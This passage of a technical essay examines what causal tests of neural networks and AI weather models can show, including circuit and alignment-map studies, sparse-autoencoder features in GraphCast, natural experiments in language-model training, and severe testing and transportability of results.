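In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether such tests single out one explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to check a huge number of candidates. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, had learned *exclusive or* (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

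Méloux and colleagues first looked for *circuits*, subsets of the network that still compute XOR perfectly after everything else is removed, and found 85. Each unit in a circuit might carry out a logical step such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had about 536 ways to assign such steps consistently with the activations, which gave 45,543 interpretations in all. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two procedures for computing XOR and looking for groups of units that matched the intermediate steps under every swap. They found 159 matches, with some for each procedure.

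The circuit test is partly to blame. In the frost network, A is a perfect circuit by itself, and so is B, because B outputs x when A is removed. Only the activations in the complete network show that B normally does nothing. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because the swaps left the rest of the network in place. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are only 16 ways to choose a run to copy from and a run to copy into, which leaves few tests that could expose a wrong explanation.

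Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer explanations for each, although this effect levelled off after four functions.

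A network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should show why.

The researchers could run every test they wanted, and many explanations passed. Their problem therefore differs from the holism that Lenhard and Winsberg described in climate models, where interactions between parts are the obstacle. Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation only has to predict behaviour or help people control it. If two explanations make the same correct predictions for every intervention that matters to an engineer, she can use either. But a causal explanation has to identify a cause, and these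 explanations identify different ones. Choosing the smallest circuit also left more than one explanation. A stricter standard would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give causal reasons for leaving out any component.

### Mappings that fit any network

A flexible alignment map makes the test even easier to pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then any procedure for a task can match any network that performs it. The proof has five assumptions:

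- the possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- every layer can produce every possible output, given suitable activations;
- the network's layers can accommodate the procedure's steps in the right order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption means that every input produces a unique pattern of activations. A sufficiently complicated map can recognise the pattern, compute the answer that the simple model predicts, and produce activations that make the network give that answer. The swap then succeeds because the map computes the answer, regardless of what the network was doing.

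Sutter and colleagues found that this can happen in practice, even when the network can't perform the task. They used Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved at different stages of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to" with the right name. The proposed procedure first detects the order in which the names appear, then chooses between them. With a flexible map, the procedure matched untrained models of every size almost perfectly, even though their weights were still random. The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps.

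A *linear* map, which only adds and subtracts multiples of the activations, as in the example with S and w, followed the model's real ability much more closely. Allowing only linear maps would therefore rule out many false matches, but it would also rule out correct explanations of any network that stores information in a more complicated way, and there is evidence that some networks do. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in this case but admit that they can't formally justify their intuition.

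Testing the map on new cases provides a further check. When the sentences used to train the map shared no names with those used to test it, the flexible map did badly, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names instead of a general rule. An untrained copy of the network is also a useful control. If a proposed explanation fits the copy equally well, the fit is not evidence of anything the network learned.

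### Activations that never occur naturally

Even with a simple map, an intervention may put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Similarly, if we copy one person's height into another person's medical record, the height and weight are both real, but the combination may describe somebody who couldn't exist. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that swapping single activations can produce unnatural states, and they also measured such states after three popular kinds of intervention. Some researchers multiply an activation by as much as 15, which makes the problem more likely.

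Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how this can mislead. It has three hidden units and classifies an input as A if their sum is above zero. Classes A and B each have two natural inputs. A researcher calculates the average difference between the two classes' activations in the layer before these units, and adds it to the class B activations to see whether the network then classifies them as A.

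| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, changed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, changed | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both changed inputs as A, but this doesn't by itself show that the researcher has found what distinguishes the classes. In the first case, the change worked only by activating unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. When Grant and colleagues moved the changed activations to the nearest point within the natural range for class A, unit 3 became inactive and the classification went back to B.

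A change can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a second signal with a value below 1 could not normally make the network choose a third class, C. After the change to the first case, a value just above 0.75 was enough. A researcher who tested the change only with weaker signals would miss this effect.

Unnatural states are harmless when later layers ignore the unusual aspect of the activations. Grant and colleagues also trained the alignment map with a penalty for moving activations away from natural ones. In a simulated task, this cut one measure of the difference from 0.032 to 0.007, while the accuracy of the swaps stayed above 99%. They warn that a smaller difference reduces the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it.

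### Using the network's natural variation

Researchers could avoid unnatural states completely by leaving the activations alone and observing how they vary across real inputs. This resembles a natural experiment, but the activations are confounded because the same input determines all of them. Suppose we add a third unit, C, to the frost network. C also equals x, but has no connection to the output. On every real night, C matches the output as closely as A does, so observing more nights could not distinguish them. Setting C to zero would show that it has no effect.

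Adjusting for confounders is difficult in a neural network, even though we can read every unit and so measure every possible confounder. The back-door formula compares cases in which the confounders are the same but the supposed cause differs. But the previous layer fully determines a unit's activation. If two inputs produce the same activations throughout that layer, they also produce the same activation in the unit, so there is nothing to compare. Researchers therefore have to adjust for only some of the other units and assume that the rest don't matter, which is the kind of assumption that intervening on a network was supposed to make unnecessary.

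Natural variation works better as a check on an intervention. It shows which combinations of activations occur, so researchers can stay within that range by taking a replacement value from a similar input. It would also show that the backup unit B is inactive on ordinary nights, but not what B does when A fails. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their interventions move a network from its natural states and repeat the interventions in different contexts.

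### Weather models with no formulas to replace

These problems also arise in forecasting with learned weather models. These models learned to predict the weather from decades of past data, so they have no convection scheme to replace. One alternative is to disturb the simulated weather and check whether the model responds as the atmosphere should.

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with the learned model Pangu-Weather. In four classical experiments, they started from steady average conditions, made local changes, and followed the effects outward. In one, they added a constant source of heat in the tropics. The model produced the pattern of winds and pressure that theory predicts around such a source, known as the Matsuno–Gill response, and large waves that spread towards the poles. They concluded that the model "encodes realistic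 physics" in all four experiments.

The experiments did not resemble the weather in the training data, so the model could not have passed by recalling similar days. That makes them a much better test than another winter of accurate forecasts. But they only test the response of the whole model. Two networks could respond to the heat source in the same way but compute that response completely differently, and the experiments wouldn't identify which internal parts produced it.

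MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, looked for such parts in DeepMind's GraphCast. GraphCast represents the globe as 40,962 points and has 16 internal layers, each with 512 numbers at every point. MacMillan and Ouellette trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites those 512 numbers as a combination of a few patterns, or *features*, from a long list. In their main example, the list contained 4,096 features, and each point could use at most 32. These features were their candidates for meaningful parts.

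One feature in the eighth layer followed tropical cyclones in all the major ocean basins. Its F1 score, which combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, was 0.48. A detector would get this score if, for example, both shares were 48%. That is far from perfect, but cyclones covered only about one point in 10,000, and the best single unit scored 0.01.

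A feature that follows cyclones might only detect spinning air. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore changed it during forecasts of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. They multiplied the feature by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every six-hour step for ten days. The larger the factor, the stronger the forecast hurricane. At 1.5, the storm grew out of control in a way no real storm could. With the other factors, it kept roughly the same path and faded after reaching land.

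MacMillan and Ouellette also checked whether the altered storms obeyed physical laws. In a real hurricane, the inward push from the pressure difference roughly balances the outward forces on the circling air. The forecasts preserved this balance for moderate changes to the feature, which suggests that the intervention hadn't simply broken the model. But they don't know whether this result reveals what the feature represents, because later layers might have restored a realistic balance after an unrealistic change.

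The experiment is good evidence that the feature affects how strong GraphCast's predicted hurricanes are. It doesn't explain why Ida was strong, because the feature represents the whole storm, not anything that made it strong. To explain Ida's strength, researchers would have to find a feature for a factor such as the warmth of the sea, show that changing that feature alters the predicted storm, and find evidence from real storms that the factor has the same effect in the atmosphere.

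Two other features rose and fell with the sea ice around the North and South Poles, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model inferred the ice from other information, but stress that they have shown only a correlation. Anything with the right yearly cycle would match the ice fairly well. When they trained an autoencoder on an untrained copy of GraphCast, its features also had daily and yearly cycles, because the weather does. But those features mostly responded to particular regions, while the trained model's features corresponded more closely to weather patterns.

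Years with unusually little ice for the season would be more informative, because a feature that only tracked the time of year would not change. Confounding could still make the feature match the ice, since those years also tend to have warmer air near the poles and GraphCast receives temperatures as input. Researchers could then alter the feature and compare the resulting forecast with one from a physical model in which they had changed the ice.

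Some features followed the grid of points on which GraphCast does its calculations and corresponded to nothing in the atmosphere. Researchers therefore cannot assume that every regular pattern inside an accurate weather model represents weather.

Researchers have not yet applied these methods to weather models extensively, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026), which presents software for exploring the models' internal activations. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) compares 3,589 GraphCast features, using separate measures for a storm's position, intensity and pressure structure. This is a stricter test than checking whether a feature is active near cyclones, because a feature could track a storm's position without tracking its intensity. The measures are still associations, so they can't show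 that GraphCast uses a feature to predict any of these attributes. The choice of features is also uncertain, because sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different ones.

### Whether explanations of a network are causal

Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, raises a more basic objection, that nothing inside a neural network is a cause. A trained network is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. It is also software, which he considers an abstract set of instructions, not the computer that runs them. If a chip overheats and gives the wrong answer, the network itself hasn't changed. On this view, a unit's activation doesn't cause the output, just as the number 2 doesn't cause 2 + 2 to equal 4.

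Buijsman accepts the experiments. He thinks we can still say that the output would have been different if an input or an internal value had been different. He finds that changes to a network can satisfy all four of the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for an intervention, apart from the requirement that the relations be causal. But mathematical relations often work in both directions. If the output is twice the input, we can calculate either from the other, yet we explain the output by the input. Buijsman answers that any computer running the network must carry out its steps in a certain order, so earlier values determine later ones and never the reverse.

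This solution also suggests the best reply to Buijsman. If explanations of a network get their direction from what happens when a computer runs it, the causal process seems to be part of the explanation. When researchers patch an activation, they change a value in a computer's memory, and the output then changes. Buijsman quotes Erasmus and colleagues, who describe a network's operations as causal processes. The explanation can be causal even though the same network can run on many computers. Biologists explain how hearts pump blood without describing a particular heart, and a diseased heart doesn't refute their explanation.

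Buijsman could answer that the physical process only helps us discover relations that hold in the abstract network anyway. As long as the computer works properly, both views imply the same result for every ablation and swap, so no experiment will settle the dispute. Neither view turns a claim about the network into a claim about the weather. The equation for a cannonball's fall is mathematical too, and it explains a real ball's fall only because gravity acts on the ball as the equation describes.

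## Using accidents of training to test what shaped a model

Changing a network's units can show how it computes an output, but not why training produced a network that works that way. Suppose a language model completes a line from an obscure poem word for word. It may have memorised the poem during training, or the line may be so conventional that any good model would guess it. The direct test is to retrain the model without the poem, but doing this for every text of interest is impractical. Each model in the Pythia family, for example, learned from about 300 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words).

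Ordinary training varies in ways that nobody designed as an experiment. A model is trained on some texts earlier than others, has a single token for some strings of characters but not for others, and has training data that ends at a certain date. If one of these divisions is arbitrary, researchers can compare the cases on either side of it to test whether that difference in training changed the model's behaviour.

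### The order of the training texts

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, define memorisation as the effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that text. They measure this ability by the text's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. For texts that the model trained on at step g, the average effect at a later *checkpoint* c, a saved copy of the model, is

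τ(g, c) = E[Y_c(g) − Y_c(∞)]

Here Y_c(g) is a text's log-likelihood at checkpoint c after the model trained on it at step g, and Y_c(∞) is what that log-likelihood would have been if the model had never trained on the text. Nobody can observe Y_c(∞) for a text the model did train on, so Lesci and colleagues estimate it with difference-in-differences, using texts the developers held out of training as the comparison group.

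For example, suppose a model's average log-likelihood for a group of texts rises from −120 just before it trains on them to −110 at a later checkpoint. Over the same period, its average for held-out texts rises from −118 to −111, because the model is getting better at English in general. The estimated effect of training on the texts is 10 − 7 = 3, which makes a text about 20 times as probable, since e³ ≈ 20.

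Lesci and colleagues applied this to eight Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The developers had saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so the researchers grouped the training texts by 1,000-step interval and sampled 100 from each group. In total, they followed 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts.

Every group of texts had some effect at first, but the smallest model kept none of it. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, and the effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on the text. By the end of the first pass through the data, many groups no longer had a statistically significant effect, and the most recent groups had the largest effects. Lesci and colleagues suggest that developers who want to use a text without the model memorising it should put it early in training.

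Pythia's developers had shuffled the texts, so nothing about a text determined when the model trained on it. The held-out texts may differ from the training texts, for example because developers sometimes remove duplicates from only one of the two sets, but the subtraction removes any constant difference in difficulty. It can't correct for held-out texts that closely resemble training texts, because the model has then partly trained on the comparison group too, and the estimate will be too small.

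Shuffling also can't show why later texts leave a stronger trace. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, falls during most of training. Lesci and colleagues think this explains the pattern, because smaller steps overwrite less of what the model has learned. But a late text is also followed by fewer other texts, which could have the same effect. Both explanations apply to every text at step 90,000, so separating them would require another training run with a different learning rate schedule.

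The models' original developers had reached a different conclusion. *Pythia* (2023) counted the texts that a model could continue exactly, and found them spread roughly at random through the training order. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different measures and statistical methods. Both results could be right. If training raises a word's probability from 20% to 25%, the log-likelihood increases, but the model may still choose a different word.

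*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that the order of training texts leaves a trace in a model. It tests whether one model derives from another by checking whether the suspect model gives higher probabilities to texts that came later in the original model's training. If the original developer shuffled the texts, an independently trained model could favour the later ones only by chance. Researchers can estimate how often chance would produce such a correlation by reshuffling the order many times. If the real order correlates more strongly with the suspect model's probabilities than any of 999 reshuffled orders, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

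Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 models that developers had adapted from the open model families Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million. A separately trained Pythia model of the same size as one of the originals showed almost no correlation with that original's training order. A test on enough texts can detect a very weak correlation, so these p-values don't mean that the effect is large.

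The eight models that Lesci and colleagues studied also saw the texts in the same order, so they don't provide eight independent shuffles. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs with different random starts and data orders, bringing the total to ten at each of five model sizes. Training was mostly stable across these runs. Researchers could use them to check whether the memorisation results depend on one particular order.

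Deliberately changing the order of training texts seems to affect only a few abilities. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) ordered texts by the variety of their verbs and found that accuracy on one kind of question construction rose by about 9 percentage points on average. The smallest models gained the most, and the model with 410 million weights didn't benefit.

### Just inside and just outside the vocabulary

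*Regression discontinuity* compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Suppose a university gives a scholarship to everyone who scores at least 60 on an exam. Scholarship students probably differ from the rest in many ways, but students who scored 60 are very similar to students who scored 59. If later earnings jump at 60, the scholarship probably caused the jump.

Language models have a similar cutoff. A program called a *tokeniser* splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common method for building the vocabulary starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, K. One string, such as "hello", might get its own token, while a slightly less common one just misses the cutoff and is split into two tokens. Continuing to join pairs beyond K produces a ranking that includes the strings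 that just missed.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, used this ranking to estimate how much having its own token changes the probability that a model gives a string. Comparing all the strings inside the vocabulary with all those outside would be misleading, because the strings inside are generally more common. They therefore estimated the jump at the cutoff:

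ψ = lim(k→K⁻) E[Y | rank = k] − lim(k→K⁺) E[Y | rank = k]

Y is the average log-probability of a string. The first term is the value that Y approaches from inside the vocabulary, and the second is the value it approaches from outside. Since there are few strings right at the cutoff, they used a wider range and fitted

Y = f(rank) + ψW

where W is 1 for strings with their own token and 0 for the others, and f describes how Y would change with rank anyway.

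Here is an invented example with K = 32,000. Strings ranked around 31,000 have an average log-probability of −7.8, and those ranked around 33,000 average −10.8. The difference is 3, but log-probability also falls by 0.2 for every 1,000 ranks on both sides of K. Extending both trends to rank 32,000 gives −8.0 and −10.6, so the estimated effect is 2.6, and the other 0.4 comes from the difference in rank.

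In their main experiment, Lesci and colleagues trained a model with 57 million weights and a vocabulary of 32,000. The average log-probability of a string was −7.72 with its own token and −10.60 without one. This difference of 2.88 means that having its own token made a string about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million weights, the difference was about 1, which made a string about 2.7 times as probable. A perfect model would show no difference, because it would give a string the same probability however the tokeniser split it. But in the small model, the effect fell early in training and then grew.

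The developers chose the vocabulary size, K, before knowing which strings would fall near the cutoff, so the cutoff is arbitrary. The method also assumes that the outcome would change smoothly around K if being a token made no difference. This is plausible because strings are ranked largely by frequency, which should not jump at 32,000. If the developers had added strings by hand, such as the names of their products, the strings on either side of the cutoff would no longer be comparable.

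The estimate also depends on the range of ranks and the shape of f. Lesci and colleagues found that it was unstable with fewer than 500 strings but steady with at least 1,000 on each side, and that more flexible curves gave similar results. Strictly, the estimate applies only to strings near the cutoff, but Lesci and colleagues think it extends further because the fitted trend is almost flat. That is reasonable for moderately rare strings, but less so for a word as common as "the", since every string that common has its own token, leaving none without one for comparison.

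Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models because developers usually don't publish the ranking beyond the cutoff, even for open models. Their study is therefore a natural experiment only in how it compares the strings. A developer who had kept the full ranking could use the method on an existing model.

### The date when the training data end

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date when its training data end. Comparing its answers to questions settled before and after that date can show whether a model that seems to forecast well is remembering what happened. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models more than 470 forecasting questions that had already been settled and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did much better on questions settled before their cutoffs, and the instruction removed only about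 half of the gap.

To check whether the later questions were just harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. The scores below are Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

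| | Questions from late 2024 | Questions after both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.204 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.136 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek's score was 0.094 better on the late-2024 questions than on the later ones, while GPT-5.1's was only 0.006 better. If the late-2024 questions were just easier, both models should have done better on them by similar amounts. The difference of 0.088 is good evidence that DeepSeek's extra months of training data helped. But those months also contained background news, so the model may not have learned every answer directly. The two models also differ in many other ways, and one might be better at topics that were common in late 2024.

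A knowledge cutoff is less exact than a vocabulary size. Li and colleagues date DeepSeek's cutoff to December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated cutoffs by testing models on events, and its estimates often differ from the developers' dates. For example, Anthropic gives April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the test detected two drops in knowledge, in September 2023 and March 2024. If knowledge fades over several months, there is no sharp jump to measure. A researcher who assumes the wrong date will also put some questions in the wrong group.

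When only one model is tested, differences between time periods can be mistaken for effects of its training. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's forecasts of research topics for periods before and after its reported training cutoff. The success rate was 74.4% before the cutoff and 72.8% after, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −5.3 to 8.5 points. The paper warns that the two periods also differ in the number of publications and perhaps in difficulty, so even a precise difference would not measure the effect of having seen the answers.

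Finding no drop is also hard to interpret. *Test of Time* (2025) gave eight models mathematics and physics questions covering 26 months, and their performance didn't fall after their training cutoffs. The models may not have seen the source material, or seeing it may not have helped them answer questions written in a new form.

### Training a weather model without strong hurricanes

Arbitrary variation can test only the factors that happened to vary. No ordinary training run leaves out every strong hurricane, so Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues left them out deliberately in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained an AI weather model, FourCastNet, on different selections of global weather data from 1979 to 2015, then tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest category.

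| Data removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| All times with a Category 3–5 storm anywhere in the tropics (about 25% of the data) | Far too weak |
| The same amount of data at random, keeping all Category 3–5 storms | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Times with a Category 3–5 storm in the Western Pacific | Much better for Pacific storms than with no strong storms in training |
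| Times with a Category 3–5 storm in the North Atlantic | Much better for Atlantic storms than with no strong storms in training |

They trained five models on each selection, starting from different random weights, so that one unlucky start could not produce the result. The random removal is an important control because having a quarter less data might otherwise explain the poor forecasts.

The models trained without any strong storms predicted that a developing storm would stop strengthening at about the maximum strength in their training data. When the forecast started with a storm already stronger than that, they predicted it would weaken. Yet they were as accurate as the other models for global weather and weaker storms, so an overall score would not have revealed the problem.

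The missing examples explain the models' failure better than another possibility Sun and colleagues considered, that the models had not learned the balance between wind and pressure in a hurricane. Models trained on all the data broke this balance about as badly near the storm's centre but still predicted much stronger storms.

This explains, in terms of training data, why the models predict weak storms, but researchers would have to use patching or ablation to investigate how the models' internal parts compute those predictions.

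The result also covers only one weather model and one kind of extreme. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports that a newer model, FGN, predicted the tracks of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the ECMWF's conventional forecasts. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' findings. Their models trained without strong storms predicted storm tracks about as well as the others, because large-scale winds, which aren't rare, mostly determine where a storm goes.

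### Cheaper experiments, and what they leave uncertain

Each FourCastNet model took about seven days to train on four specialised chips, or 700 chip-days for all 25, and newer weather models need much more computing. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change the training data without starting again. *Rewriting History* (2025) does this for language models by changing part of the data and resuming training from a checkpoint. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combines many such experiments in a single training run, which works if the experiments don't interact.

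In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where the most in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. It might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai or learned from stronger storms of the same kind elsewhere. We can't tell which from the accurate forecast alone.

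Retraining GraphCast from scratch would have been too expensive, so Sun and colleagues trained it further on altered data. They capped the recorded rainfall from similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm and left the Dubai records unchanged. The altered model predicted only slightly more than 30 mm for the Dubai storm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure well. They conclude that GraphCast had learned from distant storms.

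The result supports that conclusion, but less strongly than the hurricane experiment supports its own conclusion. The altered data removed the strong examples and also taught the model that storms which had brought 60 or 100 mm of rain brought only 30 mm. Even a model that could originally extrapolate from Dubai's weaker storms might have lowered its forecast after this training. Retraining from scratch without the strong storms would avoid this problem.

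Changing the training data also removes some confounding that remains when researchers select existing datasets. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) compares the two approaches using artificial languages. A dataset that happens to contain many examples of a rule probably comes from a language where the rule is common, and that language may be easier or harder to learn for other reasons. Researchers can separate the effect of the examples from that of the language by making the data from every language contain the same number of examples.

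Natural variation has a different advantage in that researchers can use it to study a model that already exists. Lesci and colleagues point out that training many models with and without a text, then averaging the results, shows how much a certain kind of model tends to memorise the text rather than how much one released model did. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, likewise separates the effect of a text across reshuffled training runs from its effect in the run that took place.

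Suppose a poet wants to know whether a company's model memorised her poem. If the poem came near the end of that model's training, the model may have memorised it even though most retrained copies, in which the poem came earlier, did not. The average over retrained copies would then underestimate the effect in the company's model. The order of the texts provides evidence about the company's own model, but Lesci and colleagues' method gives only an average for all the texts from the same stage of training. Her poem may be much easier or harder to memorise than most of them.

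## Judging what a passed test justifies and how far it carries

A part of a model can pass a test that it would have passed even if it were wrong. Suppose the supermarket's mistake with the windscreen covers had happened in a village, so that 50 households stopped scraping ice and 50 carried on. About 2% of radiators crack in a winter, so each group would have about one cracked radiator. Even if scraping caused half of the cracks, the covers would prevent only half a crack on average, which is too small a difference to notice. Equal numbers in the two groups would be almost no evidence about whether scraping causes cracks.

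In a town with 5,000 households in each group, if scraping caused half of the scrapers' cracks, there would be about 100 cracked radiators among the scrapers and 50 among the others. A standard significance test would detect that difference about 98% of the time, so equal numbers would be good evidence that scraping doesn't have an effect that large.

### When a pass counts as evidence

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test like the one in the town *severe*. Watson (2022) explains her principle in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* using two conditions. The data must agree with the claim, and the test would probably have produced data that disagreed with the claim if it were false. The village meets only the first condition.

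Suppose a modeller thinks a part is equally likely to be correct or incorrect, and a correct part would pass the test 95% of the time. If an incorrect part would pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the part is correct from 50% to only 54%. If an incorrect part would pass 5% of the time, a pass raises it to 95%. Mayo judges tests by their error rates rather than assigning probabilities to claims, but Watson thinks researchers can use her idea with either approach.

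By this standard, the Pinatubo eruption severely tested the water-vapour feedback. The improved winds hardly tested the ECMWF's doubled mountain height, because the modellers had chosen that height to correct the winds.

A test can be severe for one error but not for another. If scraping caused only 5% of the cracks, the town would have about 100 cracked radiators in one group and 95 in the other. The test would usually miss that difference, so passing it rules out a large effect of scraping but not a small one.

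Watson complains that the most popular tools for explaining machine-learning models don't report error rates. Some of these tools approximate an opaque model near one case with a straight line and treat the line's slope as the importance of an input. He reproduces an example in which the slope at the same point is positive, negative or zero, depending on how wide a range of inputs the line is fitted to. A researcher who reports one slope without trying other ranges has not put the explanation through a test it could fail.

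### From the tested cases to other cases

Even a severe test provides evidence only about certain cases. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist showed in 1994 that an instrument estimates only a local average treatment effect, which is the average effect among cases whose treatment the instrument changes. The effect in other cases can differ greatly.

Suppose a model of road accidents has a term for gritting, the spreading of salt on icy roads. One winter, a strike interrupts a council's salt deliveries. The council uses its reserves on the 20 coldest nights and never grits on mild nights, so the strike stops gritting only on 40 nights when the temperature is close to freezing. On those nights, the district has 2 more accidents than one would expect from a neighbouring district that still had salt.

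The modeller now has evidence that gritting prevents about 2 accidents on a night close to freezing. If she applies that figure to all 60 nights when the council normally grits, she will conclude that gritting prevents 120 accidents a winter. But if it prevents 10 accidents on each of the 20 coldest nights and 2 on each of the other 40, the true total is 280. The figure of 2 suits a council that wants to save money by gritting less often, since it would stop gritting on the warmer nights first, but it is far too low for a council considering abolishing gritting altogether.

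Even a randomised trial's result may fail to hold in a place where other causes are different. Deaton and Cartwright (2017), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, argue that the public, and sometimes researchers, trust such trials too much compared with other methods. According to *Randomised trials in context*, Cartwright, a philosopher of science, has argued elsewhere that a successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some of the participants, but that claiming it will help people in another population requires further evidence.

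*When randomization is not enough* (2026) uses this idea to discuss why trials of beta-blockers, a group of heart drugs, have had different results. The drugs have a stable capacity to lower the heart's demand for oxygen and suppress abnormal rhythms, but whether patients benefit depends on conditions that vary between populations and health systems.

If researchers know which background causes matter, they can sometimes adjust for them. Suppose gritting prevents 3 accidents per 100,000 journeys by cars with ordinary tyres, but only 0.5 by cars with winter tyres. In the district with the strike, 80% of journeys are on ordinary tyres, so gritting prevents an average of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5 accidents per 100,000 journeys. In a mountain district where only 20% of journeys are on ordinary tyres, the average is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. This calculation is correct only if tyres are the only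 relevant difference between the districts. If the mountain roads are also steeper, gritting may prevent more than 1 accident per 100,000 journeys there.

*Transporting* (2025) distinguishes this problem, which epidemiologists call *transportability*, from *generalizability*. Generalizability is whether a result holds in the wider population from which the researchers drew their sample. Researchers often used to describe only in words whether a result seemed to apply elsewhere. Formal methods for assessing this date mostly from the end of the 2000s.

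Using a model can change the background causes. Watson imagines a new hospital where doctors rely on the pneumonia predictor alone to decide who gets priority. Asthmatic patients would lose the intensive care that had made them seem low-risk, and more of them would die than predicted.

Finally, a part that passes a test may explain only some of the outcome. If the district had 300 accidents in the winter before the strike and 420 during it, the lack of gritting accounts for 40 × 2 = 80 of the additional 120. The remaining 40 must have another explanation, such as heavier traffic. The lack of gritting also doesn't explain the original 300. If heavier traffic made ungritted roads more dangerous, some of the 80 came from ice and traffic together and can't be attributed to either alone.

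### Looking for relations that stay the same

Researchers can find relations that are likely to carry over by looking for ones that have already survived a change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this idea into a statistical method in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Their method starts from the fact that a change to other variables in the system doesn't alter an outcome's relation to the full set of its direct causes, as long as whatever makes the change doesn't interfere with the outcome itself, though it often alters the outcome's relation to a proxy.

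The method needs data from at least two *environments*, such as different years, places or experimental conditions. The researcher tests every possible set of predictors, including the empty set, to see whether the outcome has the same relation to that set in every environment. She then keeps only the predictors that appear in every set that passes.

Suppose a town has 10,000 cars, and a breakdown service wants to know whether frost or scraping cracks radiators. Its records cover two winters of 100 mornings each. The first winter has 20 frosty mornings, and drivers scrape their windscreens on 90% of them. The second is colder, with 40 frosty mornings, but half the households have received windscreen covers, so drivers scrape on only 45% of the frosty mornings. Nobody scrapes on mild mornings. The table gives the number of cracked radiators per 100,000 cars each morning.

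| Predictors in the set | First winter | Second winter | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 46 | No |
| Scraping | 100 if scraped, 12 if not | 100 if scraped, 34 if not | No |
| Frost | 100 if frosty, 10 if mild | 100 if frosty, 10 if mild | Yes |
| Frost and scraping | 100 if frosty, scraped or not; 10 if mild | 100 if frosty, scraped or not; 10 if mild | Yes |

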